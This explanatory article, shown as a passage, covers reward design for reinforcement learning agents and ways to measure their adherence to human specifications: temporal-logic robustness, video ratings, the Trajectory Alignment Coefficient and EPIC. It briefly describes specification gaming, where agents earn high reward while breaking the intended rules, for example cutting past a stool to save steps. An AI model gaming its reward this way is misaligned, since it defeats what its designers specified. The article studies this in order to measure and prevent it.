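# How closely reinforcement learning agents follow human specifications under different reward designs

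## From a human specification to a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error, without needing to be shown the right moves. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring a larger total. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer needs to know only how to rate a solution, not how to find one, so the agent's performance isn't limited by human ability. In 2016, a program trained this way beat the best human player at the board game Go.

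A specification states, in words or rules, how a person wants an agent to behave. Training uses numerical rewards, so someone has to translate the specification into rewards. Sutton and Barto write in their standard textbook, which Roy quotes, that we must choose rewards such that an agent that maximises them also achieves our goals. Adherence is the degree to which the trained agent's behaviour satisfies the specification. An agent can earn high rewards and still adhere poorly, and adherence depends heavily on how people design the rewards.

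### A robot in a kitchen

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot task built in iTHOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. The robot must carry two apples and two eggs from a dining table to a sink across the room. A stool stands to the right of the table. The robot must also follow two instructions. After it puts down an item of one kind, it should fetch one of the other kind next, as long as the table still has one. It should also stay at least 1.5 metres from the stool whenever it is going to fetch an egg or carrying one to the sink. The stool rule does not apply to apples.

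The task is to get all four items into the sink. The behaviour specification consists of two orders about how the robot does this, alternate and avoid. The full specification is the task plus both orders. A robot that takes the shortest route moves both eggs first and goes right past the stool, so it completes the task but breaks both orders.

At every moment the agent has a description of the kitchen, called the state. Here the state is a list of thirty numbers: two coordinates each for the four items, the stool, the sink and the robot itself, four numbers for the direction the robot faces, and three per item to mark whether that item is on the table, held or in the sink. In each state the agent chooses one of five actions: move ahead a quarter of a metre, turn left, turn right, pick up the nearest item, or put down the held item. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability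 of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy. One run through the chore is called an episode.

The reward function r(s, a) gives the agent a number at each step. For the kitchen task Qian and colleagues describe it as +10 for each item that reaches the sink and −0.1 for each step taken. The sum over an episode is the return:

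r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 they count in full, but with γ = 0.99 the ten points for an egg that reaches the sink at step 100 count for about 3.7. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return and uses no other information about what the person wanted.

That reward contains no term for alternating or for the stool, and following the orders takes extra steps. Subtraction from the totals that Qian and colleagues publish gives an average task reward of about 31.6 points for agents they trained on that reward alone, and about 27.6 for agents that also received expert-written rewards for the two orders and obeyed both in every run. The four-point difference is about forty extra steps at a penalty of 0.1 per step, which fits those totals, although the environment code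 that accompanies the task description lists 0.01. Maximising the task reward alone therefore means breaking the orders wherever they lengthen the route.

### The reward design problem

Choosing a reward function is thus a problem in its own right, and Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, formalized it in a way that later work has kept. They were thinking of animals as much as machines. Natural selection favors reproductive success, but animals act from minute to minute on hunger, thirst or curiosity. The paper uses a fitness function, separate from the reward function, to score an agent's whole history. It defines the best reward function for a given agent as the one that produces the highest average fitness across the environments the agent might face.

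Later papers pack this into four parts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a system in which a language model writes reward code, give a tuple that amounts to:

P = ⟨M, 𝓡, A, F⟩

M is the world model, which consists of the states, actions and transition function. In the kitchen, this is everything except the scoring. 𝓡 is the space of reward functions open to the designer. A is the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy, A(R). F is the fitness function, which scores the trained policy. The designer's aim is to find the R in 𝓡 that makes F(A(R)) as large as possible. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark for methods that propose and revise rewards automatically, uses the expected score, which makes sense because two training runs on the same reward can produce different policies.

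An agent can score higher on F when it is trained on a different reward. Singh and colleagues tested this with a simple learning agent in a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry, and drinking added nothing. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many led to higher fitness than the best reward based on fitness alone, and all of those penalised thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. When a reward function favoured not being thirsty too strongly, the agent ate too rarely.

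This is a toy world, and the advantage depends on the learner's limits. With unlimited time to explore, an agent trained on fitness alone would presumably find out that water leads to food. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, says of the earlier results that a well-chosen reward makes up for some of the agent's limited computing resources. All real agents have such limits. In the kitchen, the obvious fitness function is a score at the end for four deliveries with both orders kept, but a robot that moves at random would hardly ever earn it. So the environment's settings include intermediate rewards, with ten points for picking up the right item, minus five for the wrong one, and a term for distance, even though being near an egg has no value in itself.

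Keeping fitness apart from reward also gives the designer an independent check. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a grasping reward that combines the gripper's nearness to an object, its contact with the object and the object's height, while the designer judges the arm by how reliably it picks the object up. If the designer judged the arm by the reward instead, a gripper that only rested against the object would look fairly good. Earning high reward while failing the specification is called specification gaming, and a designer who judges an agent by its training reward will miss it.

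Researchers still have to supply F, and they do so in different ways. Ma and colleagues use the benchmark's own measure of success as a ground-truth reward, one that experimenters accept as the correct statement of the specification when they score results. *RDA* (2026), on another automated reward designer, defines a score for how well a policy's behaviour matches a text or video instruction. Qian and colleagues allow access to F only at evaluation, never while the reward is being written. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on a racing game, likewise assumes no access to F during the search, and notes that success can be too vague or too complex to define in numbers.

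A fair objection to the whole scheme is that someone who cannot write down a good reward may be no better at writing down a fitness function. But F has a simpler task, because it only has to evaluate finished policies, which a person can do by watching videos. A reward function has to return a number at every training step, and Qian and colleagues trained the kitchen robot's movements for 1.5 million steps.

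### Where adherence is lost

Between the wish and the trained robot lie a specification, a reward function and a training run, and adherence can go missing at each.

A specification may misstate what the person wants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* observes that people describing a task usually state what they want done and leave out much of how, and it also reports task descriptions that were inaccurate. The kitchen orders specify which kind of item comes next and where the robot may go with an egg, but not how hard it may squeeze. If the stool order is meant to keep eggs from breaking, a robot that rounds the stool at 1.6 metres and then crushes the egg has followed the order but defeated its purpose. A reward function that matches the wording perfectly will not fix this problem.

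The reward may misstate the specification. Roy attributes this to designers writing the reward with certain situations in mind, while the agent, exploring a large environment, ends up in others. The error was simpler in the kitchen, where Qian and colleagues had a language model write rewards for the two orders in flat form, meaning that the reward could depend only on the current state and action. The stool order covered the whole way to an egg and back, but the generated code applied the penalty only at the step on which the robot picked up or put down an item, and the trained robots did not avoid the stool. The flat form was partly responsible, because the thirty numbers do not show which item an empty-handed robot is heading for, and some specifications cannot be expressed by any flat reward.

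Training may fail to optimise the reward. The kitchen chore can take up to about 240 steps. With five actions to choose from at each step, there are roughly 10¹⁶⁸ possible sequences, and an agent tries only a tiny fraction of them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the extreme case of a robot that receives only a success signal when it completes its task. Such a reward may match the designer's intent well but still be too sparse for the robot to learn from.

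Agents also fail under richer rewards, though less severely. Qian and colleagues trained agents to collect and deliver supplies in a grid called Rescue World, with an order to stay out of danger zones while carrying them. Experts wrote the rewards by hand in a form that could express every order, yet 20% of the trained policies fell short of the maximum score on the danger zones. In the kitchen, where experts also wrote the rewards, the team found that getting the robot to alternate depended heavily on the scale of the reward for doing so.

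Fixing one of these faults can worsen another. Giving the robot points for being near an egg speeds up learning, but it can also teach the robot to linger beside eggs. Roy notes that designing a reward function for efficient learning often conflicts with designing it to produce the intended behaviour.

An experimenter can partly tell the faults apart by comparing return with fitness. A low return points to training, since the policy is not earning the reward available. A high return with low fitness points to the reward function. If both are high and the person is still unhappy, the fault is in the specification or in the fitness function derived from it. The test is rough because it requires an estimate of the highest possible return, which few people know outside small simulations.

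### Kinds of reward, and two meanings of "hierarchical"

A hand-designed reward is one that a person writes and tunes, such as the +10 and −0.1 of the kitchen task. A language-derived reward comes from a language model that turns a description in words into code, preference labels or scores. Both terms describe a reward's origin, and either kind can take any of several forms. A flat reward depends only on the current state and action. A subtask-level reward has one part for choosing among subtasks and another for carrying them out. A priority-ranked reward makes some requirements count before others. Origin and form are easy to confuse in an experiment. If a language model's subtask-level reward beats a person's flat one, either the language model or the subtasks could be the reason.

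Researchers use "hierarchical" for both subtask-level and priority-ranked rewards, which have little in common. Qian and colleagues use it for subtasks, which in their kitchen task are fetching an apple, fetching an egg, placing an apple and placing an egg. Each subtask is an option, a stretch of up to about thirty steps that the agent selects as a unit, and clearing the table takes eight options. One part of the reward favours fetching an egg after placing an apple, and the other penalises being near the stool during the egg options only. Some of the earlier work they found on hierarchical rewards used the word for the relative importance of several flat rewards. A kitchen reward of this kind might rank avoiding the stool first, alternation second and speed last, and it would not need any subtasks.

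## Measuring adherence in the agent's behaviour

After training, an experimenter runs the policy and must score its behaviour. The choice of measure matters because two reasonable measures can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

### Success and violations

The simplest measure is the success rate, which is the fraction of test episodes that end with the task complete. In the kitchen, an episode counts as complete if two apples and two eggs are in the sink at the end. A robot that delivers all four items but disobeys both orders about its route scores 100%, the same as an obedient robot. Running more test episodes won't help, because the measure uses only the final state. A graded score, such as the number of items delivered, has the same problem.

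To measure adherence, the evaluator needs the robot's whole path and can count the violations along it. The same violations can give different rates, all correct, depending on what the evaluator divides by. Suppose the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the stool for three steps in a row while carrying an egg. It has broken the stool order on 1.25% of the steps in a 240-step episode. But the order applies only during the four egg subtasks, which together take at most about 120 steps, so the robot disobeyed on at least about 2.5% of the steps where it could have. If it does this in every episode, it breaks the order in 100% of episodes.

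Unlike a flat reward function, an evaluator with a recording of the full episode can see which item an empty-handed robot eventually picked up and apply the stool order to the steps leading up to the pickup.

The rules of the environment can also limit a violation count. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, train simulated cars and other robots on lists of formal requirements, and they end an episode as soon as the agent breaks a safety requirement. A car that hits the wall at the first bend and a car that hits it just before the finish line therefore have one crash each. Their driving task has one safety requirement (never hit the wall), one target (complete a lap in time) and five comfort requirements, such as staying within speed limits and steering gently. Rewards on different scales are hard to compare, so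 the team scores every episode with a separate measure:

F = safety + ½ · target + ¼ · comfort

Safety is 1 if the car never hit the wall and 0 otherwise. Target is 1 if the car completed its lap and 0 otherwise. Comfort is the fraction of steps on which each comfort requirement held, averaged over the five requirements. With these weights, a score of at least 1 means that the episode was safe, and a score of at least 1.5 means that the car also completed its lap.

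That reading works for one episode but not for an average. If nine laps score 1.65 each and a tenth ends in a crash and scores 0.15, the average is still 1.5. Comfort also doesn't affect whether an episode reaches 1.5, so if a designer classed the stool order as a comfort requirement, a robot could ignore it at every step and still pass.

### Conditional and joint adherence

Suppose a robot runs for 100 episodes. It finishes the task in 90 of them, and in 72 of those 90 it breaks no rule. Three percentages follow:

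- success: 90/100 = 90%
- adherence among finishers: 72/90 = 80%
- joint adherence: 72/100 = 72%

Joint adherence is the completion rate multiplied by adherence among finishers, which for the first robot is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Adherence among finishers helps with diagnosis because it separates obedience from competence, but it excludes failed episodes, so it can make an agent that fails often look better than it is. A second robot that finishes only 50 of 100 episodes, 45 of them without a violation, has 90% adherence among finishers but only 45% joint adherence. The first robot is the better choice for anyone who wants the table cleared without violations, even though its adherence among finishers is lower.

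Another measure is the share of all episodes, finished or not, that had no violation. The first robot would then score between 72% and 82%, depending on how many of its ten unfinished episodes had violations. This is a poor number to report alone, because a robot that never moves will usually score 100% on avoiding the stool.

The same problem arises when experimenters compare reward functions. Qian and colleagues calculate adherence percentages for language-derived rewards only over candidates whose agents completed the task, so readers need to see the completion rates as well.

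All of these percentages are estimates. With 72 successes in 100 episodes, the true joint rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 81%. Rare violations are harder to rule out. A robot that breaks a rule in 3% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test episodes without a violation.

### Return under a ground-truth reward

An experimenter who has written a ground-truth reward can measure adherence by averaging the total reward the policy earns under it per episode. Qian and colleagues do this with a handcrafted reward for each order, and also report a total that includes the task reward. The average under the ground-truth reward shows how far an agent fell short, which a pass-or-fail measure does not.

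However, an average return mixes how often an agent disobeys with how badly. Suppose the ground-truth reward subtracts one point for each step too close to the stool. One robot strays too close for a single step in every episode. Another keeps its distance in 99 episodes out of 100 but spends 100 steps too close in the other. Both average −1, even though the first robot disobeys in 100 times as many episodes. The second may still be worse if a violation can cause serious harm, and the average doesn't show that either.

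Adding the task reward creates another problem, because an agent can then make up for violations with speed. At 0.1 points per step, a robot that saves thirty steps by cutting past the stool gains three points. If it spends two steps too close to the stool, it loses two points but still scores one point more than the robot that obeyed.

Qian and colleagues therefore also report a stricter measure, the share of trained policies that reach the maximum possible return for an order. A single lapse in the test episodes disqualifies a policy, even if its average return is high. But this means a policy that makes one wrong step counts the same as one that ignores the order entirely. The share is also coarse when there are few policies. With five training runs, each policy accounts for twenty percentage points.

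A perfect score shows adherence only to what the ground-truth reward measures. In one of the team's experiments, agents trained on expert-written flat rewards scored perfectly on the instruction about the stool by avoiding it during every subtask, including the apple subtasks, where the instruction did not apply. The ground-truth reward penalised only closeness to the stool during egg subtasks, so the score did not reflect this unnecessary caution. The caution is a fault only if the person wanted the robot to take the shorter route during apple subtasks.

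### The probability of satisfying a formula

Points are not the only way to state a specification exactly. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Half of the alternation order looks like this:

G( (place apple ∧ egg on table) → (¬pick apple U pick egg) )

Under this formula, whenever the robot puts down an apple while an egg is still on the table, it must not pick up another apple until it has picked up an egg. A second formula states the same rule with apples and eggs swapped. The task is F(all four items in the sink), and the evaluator can join these formulas with "and" into one formula φ.

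*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) defines the relevant measure as the probability that a run of policy π from the initial state satisfies φ. An evaluator with an exact model of a small environment can calculate this probability. Otherwise, the evaluator estimates it as the share of sampled episodes that satisfy φ. For the robot in the earlier example, this share is the joint adherence of 72%. The formula has to include the task, because a robot that never puts anything down trivially satisfies both alternation formulas.

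The policy that maximises this probability can differ from the one that maximises return. *DeepLTL* (2024), on training agents to follow LTL instructions, gives an example adapted from earlier work by Voloshin and colleagues, in which an agent chooses between two actions. Action a always leads to an endless loop that satisfies the formula, while action b leads to such a loop with probability 0.99 and to a dead end with probability 0.01. Action a therefore gives the higher probability of satisfying the formula, but maximising the ordinary discounted return leads the agent to choose b.

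This can happen when the loop that *b* leads to gives reward more often. Suppose the agent earns one point whenever it passes a goal state, with γ = 0.99. A loop that passes the goal every step returns 100 points, and one that passes it every second step returns about 50. If *b* leads to the faster loop, its expected return is about 99 even with the dead end included, against about 50 for *a*. *DeepLTL* corrects this with a discount based on the number of visits to the goal instead of time, which ranks *a* above *b* again.

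A satisfaction probability doesn't measure how badly an agent violates a specification. If a robot is ordered to stay at least 1.5 metres from a stool, passing it at 1.49 metres and knocking it over both count as failures.

### Robustness: how narrowly a rule was kept

Signal temporal logic, or STL, applies the same operators to measured quantities such as distance or speed. This gives the evaluator a margin, called robustness, as well as a verdict. *Video2STL* (2026), which uses it in robot learning, credits the idea to Fainekos and Pappas (2009) and Donzé and Maler (2010). Every basic condition has the form f(x(t)) ≥ 0, where x(t) is the state at time t, and its robustness ρ is the value f(x(t)). Larger formulas follow from five rules:

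- not φ: −ρ(φ)
- φ and ψ: the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- φ or ψ: the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- always φ: the smallest value of ρ(φ) over time
- eventually φ: the largest value of ρ(φ) over time

For the stool order, let d(t) be the robot's distance from the stool in metres at each step of an egg subtask. The condition is d(t) − 1.5 ≥ 0, and it must always hold, so

ρ = minₜ (d(t) − 1.5)

If the distances are 2.0, 1.7 and 1.6, the margins are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The robustness is therefore 0.1, meaning the robot kept the order by ten centimetres. If the last distance were 1.4, the robustness would be −0.1. A positive value guarantees that the path satisfies the formula, and a negative value that it does not. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) notes that a value of exactly zero guarantees neither.

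The margin distinguishes paths that satisfy a specification comfortably from those that barely do. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) compares several paths that avoid a forbidden region. One barely clears it, so its robustness is near zero. A count of violations treats that path like the others, although a slightly worse sensor or a gust of wind could make it enter the region. In an example from *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), a path that enters a region it should avoid scores −0.05, so a small correction would repair it.

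Robustness depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that dips to 1.4 metres once and a robot that stays at 1.4 metres for the whole trip both get −0.1. Some researchers have changed the formula to address limitations like this. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) replaces the worst moment with averages, and *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for time as well as distance.

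Combining requirements measured in different units also causes problems. If the evaluator joins the stool order to a time limit with "and", the formula takes the smaller of a number of metres and a number of seconds. Someone has to decide how many seconds should count the same as a metre, and that decision can determine which robot scores higher.

Averaging over episodes can hide failures, as average returns do. Nine episodes at +0.3 and one at −0.5 give a mean of +0.22, which looks like a pass. It is safer to report both the share of episodes below zero and the lowest value.

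### People rating videos

Ground-truth rewards and formulas both require someone to formalise the specification, whereas people can watch the agent and judge it against the original words. Qian and colleagues recruited participants online, showed them videos of agents in Rescue World and in a salad-making game, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched a written order. Thirty people gave usable responses, fifteen for each task.

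The participants did not know which kind of reward had produced which agent. This blind rating matters because a rater who knows which agent comes from the new method may score it more generously. The team also used attention checks, questions that anyone watching should answer correctly. People who click at random give similar scores to good and bad agents, so including their ratings makes a real difference between methods look smaller.

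Rater agreement shows whether the specification and the videos were clear enough to judge. An average of 3 could mean that everyone found the agent mediocre, or that half gave it a 1 and half a 5 because they read the order differently. Raw agreement can mislead when most agents behave well. Suppose two raters each approve 90% of the videos. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 85%, that is only a sixth of the possible improvement over chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is this fraction:

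κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

Qian and colleagues also report how many policies received a perfect score from every rater, which is a harder test than a high average.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* uses a vision-language model to compare racing agents in pairs from video and driving data. The resulting preferences are used to select the best agent and to help screen new reward functions before training, through a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. All the human feedback comes from one author, which is sensible for guiding a search, but as a measurement it lacks blinding and a second rater.

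Ratings work best for behaviour that is easy to see. Most viewers could tell whether a robot alternates between apples and eggs, but few could tell 1.4 metres from 1.6 in a video. Raters also watch a limited number of clips, so they will probably miss a violation that happens once in a hundred episodes.

### Whether people can check a formal rule

If a formula doesn't match what a person meant, a robot can satisfy it in every episode and still not do what they wanted. Engineers use "verification" for checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and "validation" for checking that those requirements are the right ones. Supporters of temporal logic often argue that people can validate formulas by reading them.

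Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable to people. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors, so they tested it on 62 adults, some of them experts in formal methods. Each participant saw thirty setups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a signal temporal logic (STL) rule for the blue team's movements. For each setup, the participant had to decide whether the rule was valid (every route that satisfied it would win the game), allowed routes on which blue lost, or could not be satisfied by any route.

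Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. This is better than the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers, but worse than the score of about 50% they would have got by always answering "valid", since half of the rules in the pool were valid.

Participants were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but wrong more often than right about rules that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one way to win. Participants preferred rules in English to formulas and decision trees, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, though they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

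In a follow-up meant to make people think harder, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested 55 people on a similar game with two possible answers, valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw example routes before they answered. To call a rule valid, they had to draw three routes that obeyed it and won, and to call it invalid, one route that obeyed it and lost. For one of these groups, software checked that each route obeyed the rule. A control group answered without drawing routes.

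| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no checks | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, even though the groups that drew routes spent almost twice as long. Without the software checks, 34% of the routes people drew broke the rule. The overall accuracy of 65% is not clearly better than the earlier 45%, because guessing between two answers gives 50%.

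Both studies used an abstract game and a single session, many participants were new to formal logic, and the two teams came from the same laboratory. Specialists who work with one robot for years might do better. However, the rules were simpler than those most real robots need, and the participants knew exactly what counted as winning, while many people are less sure what they want.

More readable notation may help a little. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) splits a long formula into levels. In a survey of 25 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, respondents understood this form faster and more accurately than the standard one. But the researchers excluded respondents with low accuracy, so the result applies only to people who had already grasped the basics. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured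 Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to explain each part of a formula in words and discusses drawing formulas as timelines. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) lets people correct a generated STL formula without reading the notation.

Another approach is to ask people about examples instead of rules. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers who knew LTL judged whether a particular run satisfied a formula. They were right more often than participants in the capture-the-flag experiment, but they also had more training and only two answers to choose from, so the comparison is loose. Still, judging one run is easier than imagining every run that a rule allows.

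*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) builds on this kind of judgement. A program starts with a large set of candidate formulas, shows a person example runs, and discards every formula that conflicts with the person's answers. For a delivery robot, the person might accept a run in which the robot picks up an object and then delivers it, and reject one in which it does both at the same moment. If each answer removed half of the candidates, twenty answers would reduce a million formulas to about one. The method can find the right formula only if it is among the candidates, and a person who misjudges a run may eliminate it.

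## Measuring agreement between a reward function and human judgement

Experimenters can also use human judgements to test a reward function before training an agent on it. A person compares recorded runs, and the experimenter checks whether the preferred runs earn higher returns.

Comparing a reward function directly with human judgement takes much less computation than training an agent on it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives two further reasons not to rely on training alone. The first is that a good reward looks bad if the learning algorithm fails to optimise it. The second is that an agent trained on a bad reward can still behave well. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward puts C above B. The trained agent still goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the person likes least.

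### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this check, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which the *Gran Turismo* researchers later used to screen rewards. A trajectory is the record of one run, with its states and actions in order. The calculation has three steps:

1. A person looks at pairs of trajectories and decides for each pair which one is better, or that they are equally good.
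2. The experimenter computes the return of every trajectory, using the reward function and its discount factor, and orders the same pairs by return.
3. The experimenter compares the two sets of answers with a standard statistic for rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of pairs on which the person and the returns agree about which trajectory is better.
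- Q is the number of pairs on which they disagree.
- X₀ is the number of pairs with equal returns where the person had a preference.
- Y₀ is the number of pairs the person called equal but whose returns differ.

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that the returns reverse every preference.

Suppose a person compares ten pairs of kitchen runs. The returns agree with seven of the answers and disagree with two. In the tenth pair both robots took the same number of steps, but only one kept away from the stool, and the reward has no term for the stool. The returns are therefore equal, although the person preferred the careful robot. So P = 7, Q = 2, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0:

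σ = (7 − 2) / √(10 × 9) ≈ 0.53

The tie lowers the score less than a disagreement would. With eight agreements and two disagreements, the score would be 0.6, and with seven and three, it would be 0.4. When there are no ties, a score of σ means that (1 + σ)/2 of the pairs agree, so 0.6 corresponds to 80% agreement.

The coefficient also works when the choice is between gambles. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that can drive safely (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth option drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The penalty for a crash would have to exceed 90 to reverse the order. The reward matches human judgement on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.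 This is fairly high for a reward that would train a car to take a one-in-ten chance of crashing rather than stay parked, because the coefficient gives every pair the same weight, however serious the mistake.

Some changes to a reward do not affect the score. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves the order of the returns. Potential-based shaping, which adds a reward for progress without changing which policy is best, also preserves this order in tasks that never end, provided that both trajectories in a pair start from the same distribution of states. Most real episodes end, however, so part of the shaping remains in the return. After 240 steps with γ = 0.99, this remainder is about 9% of the value that the shaping assigns to the last state, which could reverse the order of two trajectories with similar returns.

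To test how many trajectories a person has to judge, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions in a small grid world on samples of different sizes and compared the results with scores from 1,200 trajectories. The average correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, which form 66 pairs, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. The team used the task's own score in place of a person's preferences and deliberately picked trajectories of low, medium and high quality. Twelve trajectories would probably be too few for a kitchen, where far more can go wrong than in a small grid.

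Researchers have also used the coefficient to score EARS, a method for deriving rewards from language.

### Two studies with practitioners

The first test with people involved 11 participants who had experience with reinforcement learning. They worked on a four-by-four version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues used, in which the agent should spend as little time hungry as possible. Each participant saw twelve trajectories that a domain expert had supposedly ranked, and then judged which of two reward functions was better, four times under each of three conditions.

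| Information given | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The team determined which reward was better by training agents on both with three learning algorithms and many settings. With the coefficient, the improvements in participants' choices and workload were statistically significant. Participants also finished faster, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the time excludes ranking the trajectories.

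Most of the choices should have been easy. In eleven of the twelve pairs, agents trained with one reward were free of hunger for an average of fewer than two of 200 steps, compared with about 30 to 52 for the other. Yet more than half of the participants did no better than chance when they saw only the reward functions. The study therefore shows how hard it is to judge a reward by reading it, but it provides little evidence about choosing between two decent ones. The expert ranking was also artificial, because it came from the same measure of hunger that the team later used to score the agents. This gave the coefficient an advantage that it would lack with a real, inconsistent expert.

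In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven other practitioners a harder task: tuning a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down between two flags. The reward had eight weights, including ones for distance from the pad, tilt, engine use and crashing. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever participants changed a weight, they saw the new returns for both clips in each pair. Six also saw the coefficient, and the other five were the control group.

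Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the control group (p = 0.042). The group with the coefficient also reported about 30% lower workload. Since the control group could have counted the agreements themselves, the benefit seems to come from having one number to improve.

With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Four of the five control participants produced rewards whose agents never landed on the pad, and the fifth reached 99%. One more success like that would have doubled the group's average. The score also didn't save much labour. Participants who had it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

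### Turning the coefficient into a training loss

If people spend dozens of attempts raising a score, a computer might as well do it. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for the usual method, gradient descent, which changes the weights a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the error. A small change in a weight usually reverses no pair at all, so the score stays the same and gives no direction. Muslimani and colleagues replace it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC:

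loss = 1 − average of [ y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)) ]

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories. The label y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The tanh function turns any difference in returns into a number between −1 and 1, and α sets how sharply. For a very large α, each agreement contributes 1 and each disagreement −1, so the average becomes (P − Q)/(P + Q), which is the coefficient when there are no ties.

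Cross-entropy, the usual loss for learning rewards from preferences, responds much more strongly to large mistakes than Soft-TAC does. Suppose the current reward puts the worse trajectory five points ahead. With α = 1, the gradient with respect to this gap is about 0.99 under cross-entropy, so the pair has a strong effect on the weights. Under Soft-TAC the gradient is about 0.0002, and the pair has almost no effect. The small gradient helps if the person chose the wrong trajectory by accident, but if the label is right and the reward is badly wrong, training largely ignores the mistake.

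The benefit varied in experiments with human labels. In Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad in 70% of runs, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference was not significant. Agents trained on the environment's own reward landed on the pad in 100% of runs. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents earned returns of about 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy, compared with 2,540 when trained on the true reward.

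The advantage was clearer in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*. Agents averaged 270.7 seconds per lap with a reward learned using Soft-TAC, compared with 277.7 using cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default reward. However, the preferences came automatically from lap times, so this comparison tested the loss rather than human judgement. In another experiment, experts ranked races by how aggressive the driving looked, and these rankings were used to learn an aggressive reward and a timid one. Agents trained on the aggressive reward collided and left the track more often, consistent with the experts' rankings.

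Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, with noise-free labels and as α grows without limit, the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that order every labelled pair correctly, provided at least one such reward is available. The proof covers only labelled trajectories, and the experiments used α = 1.

### Distances between reward functions

In a benchmark with a ground-truth reward, an experimenter can compare another reward with it directly, without human preferences. Subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading, though. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large number moves it far from the original but doesn't change how it ranks policies. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

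Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores these harmless differences. It compares reward functions that can depend on all three parts of a transition: the state s, the action a and the next state s′.

**Remove shaping.** The experimenter replaces each reward R with a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

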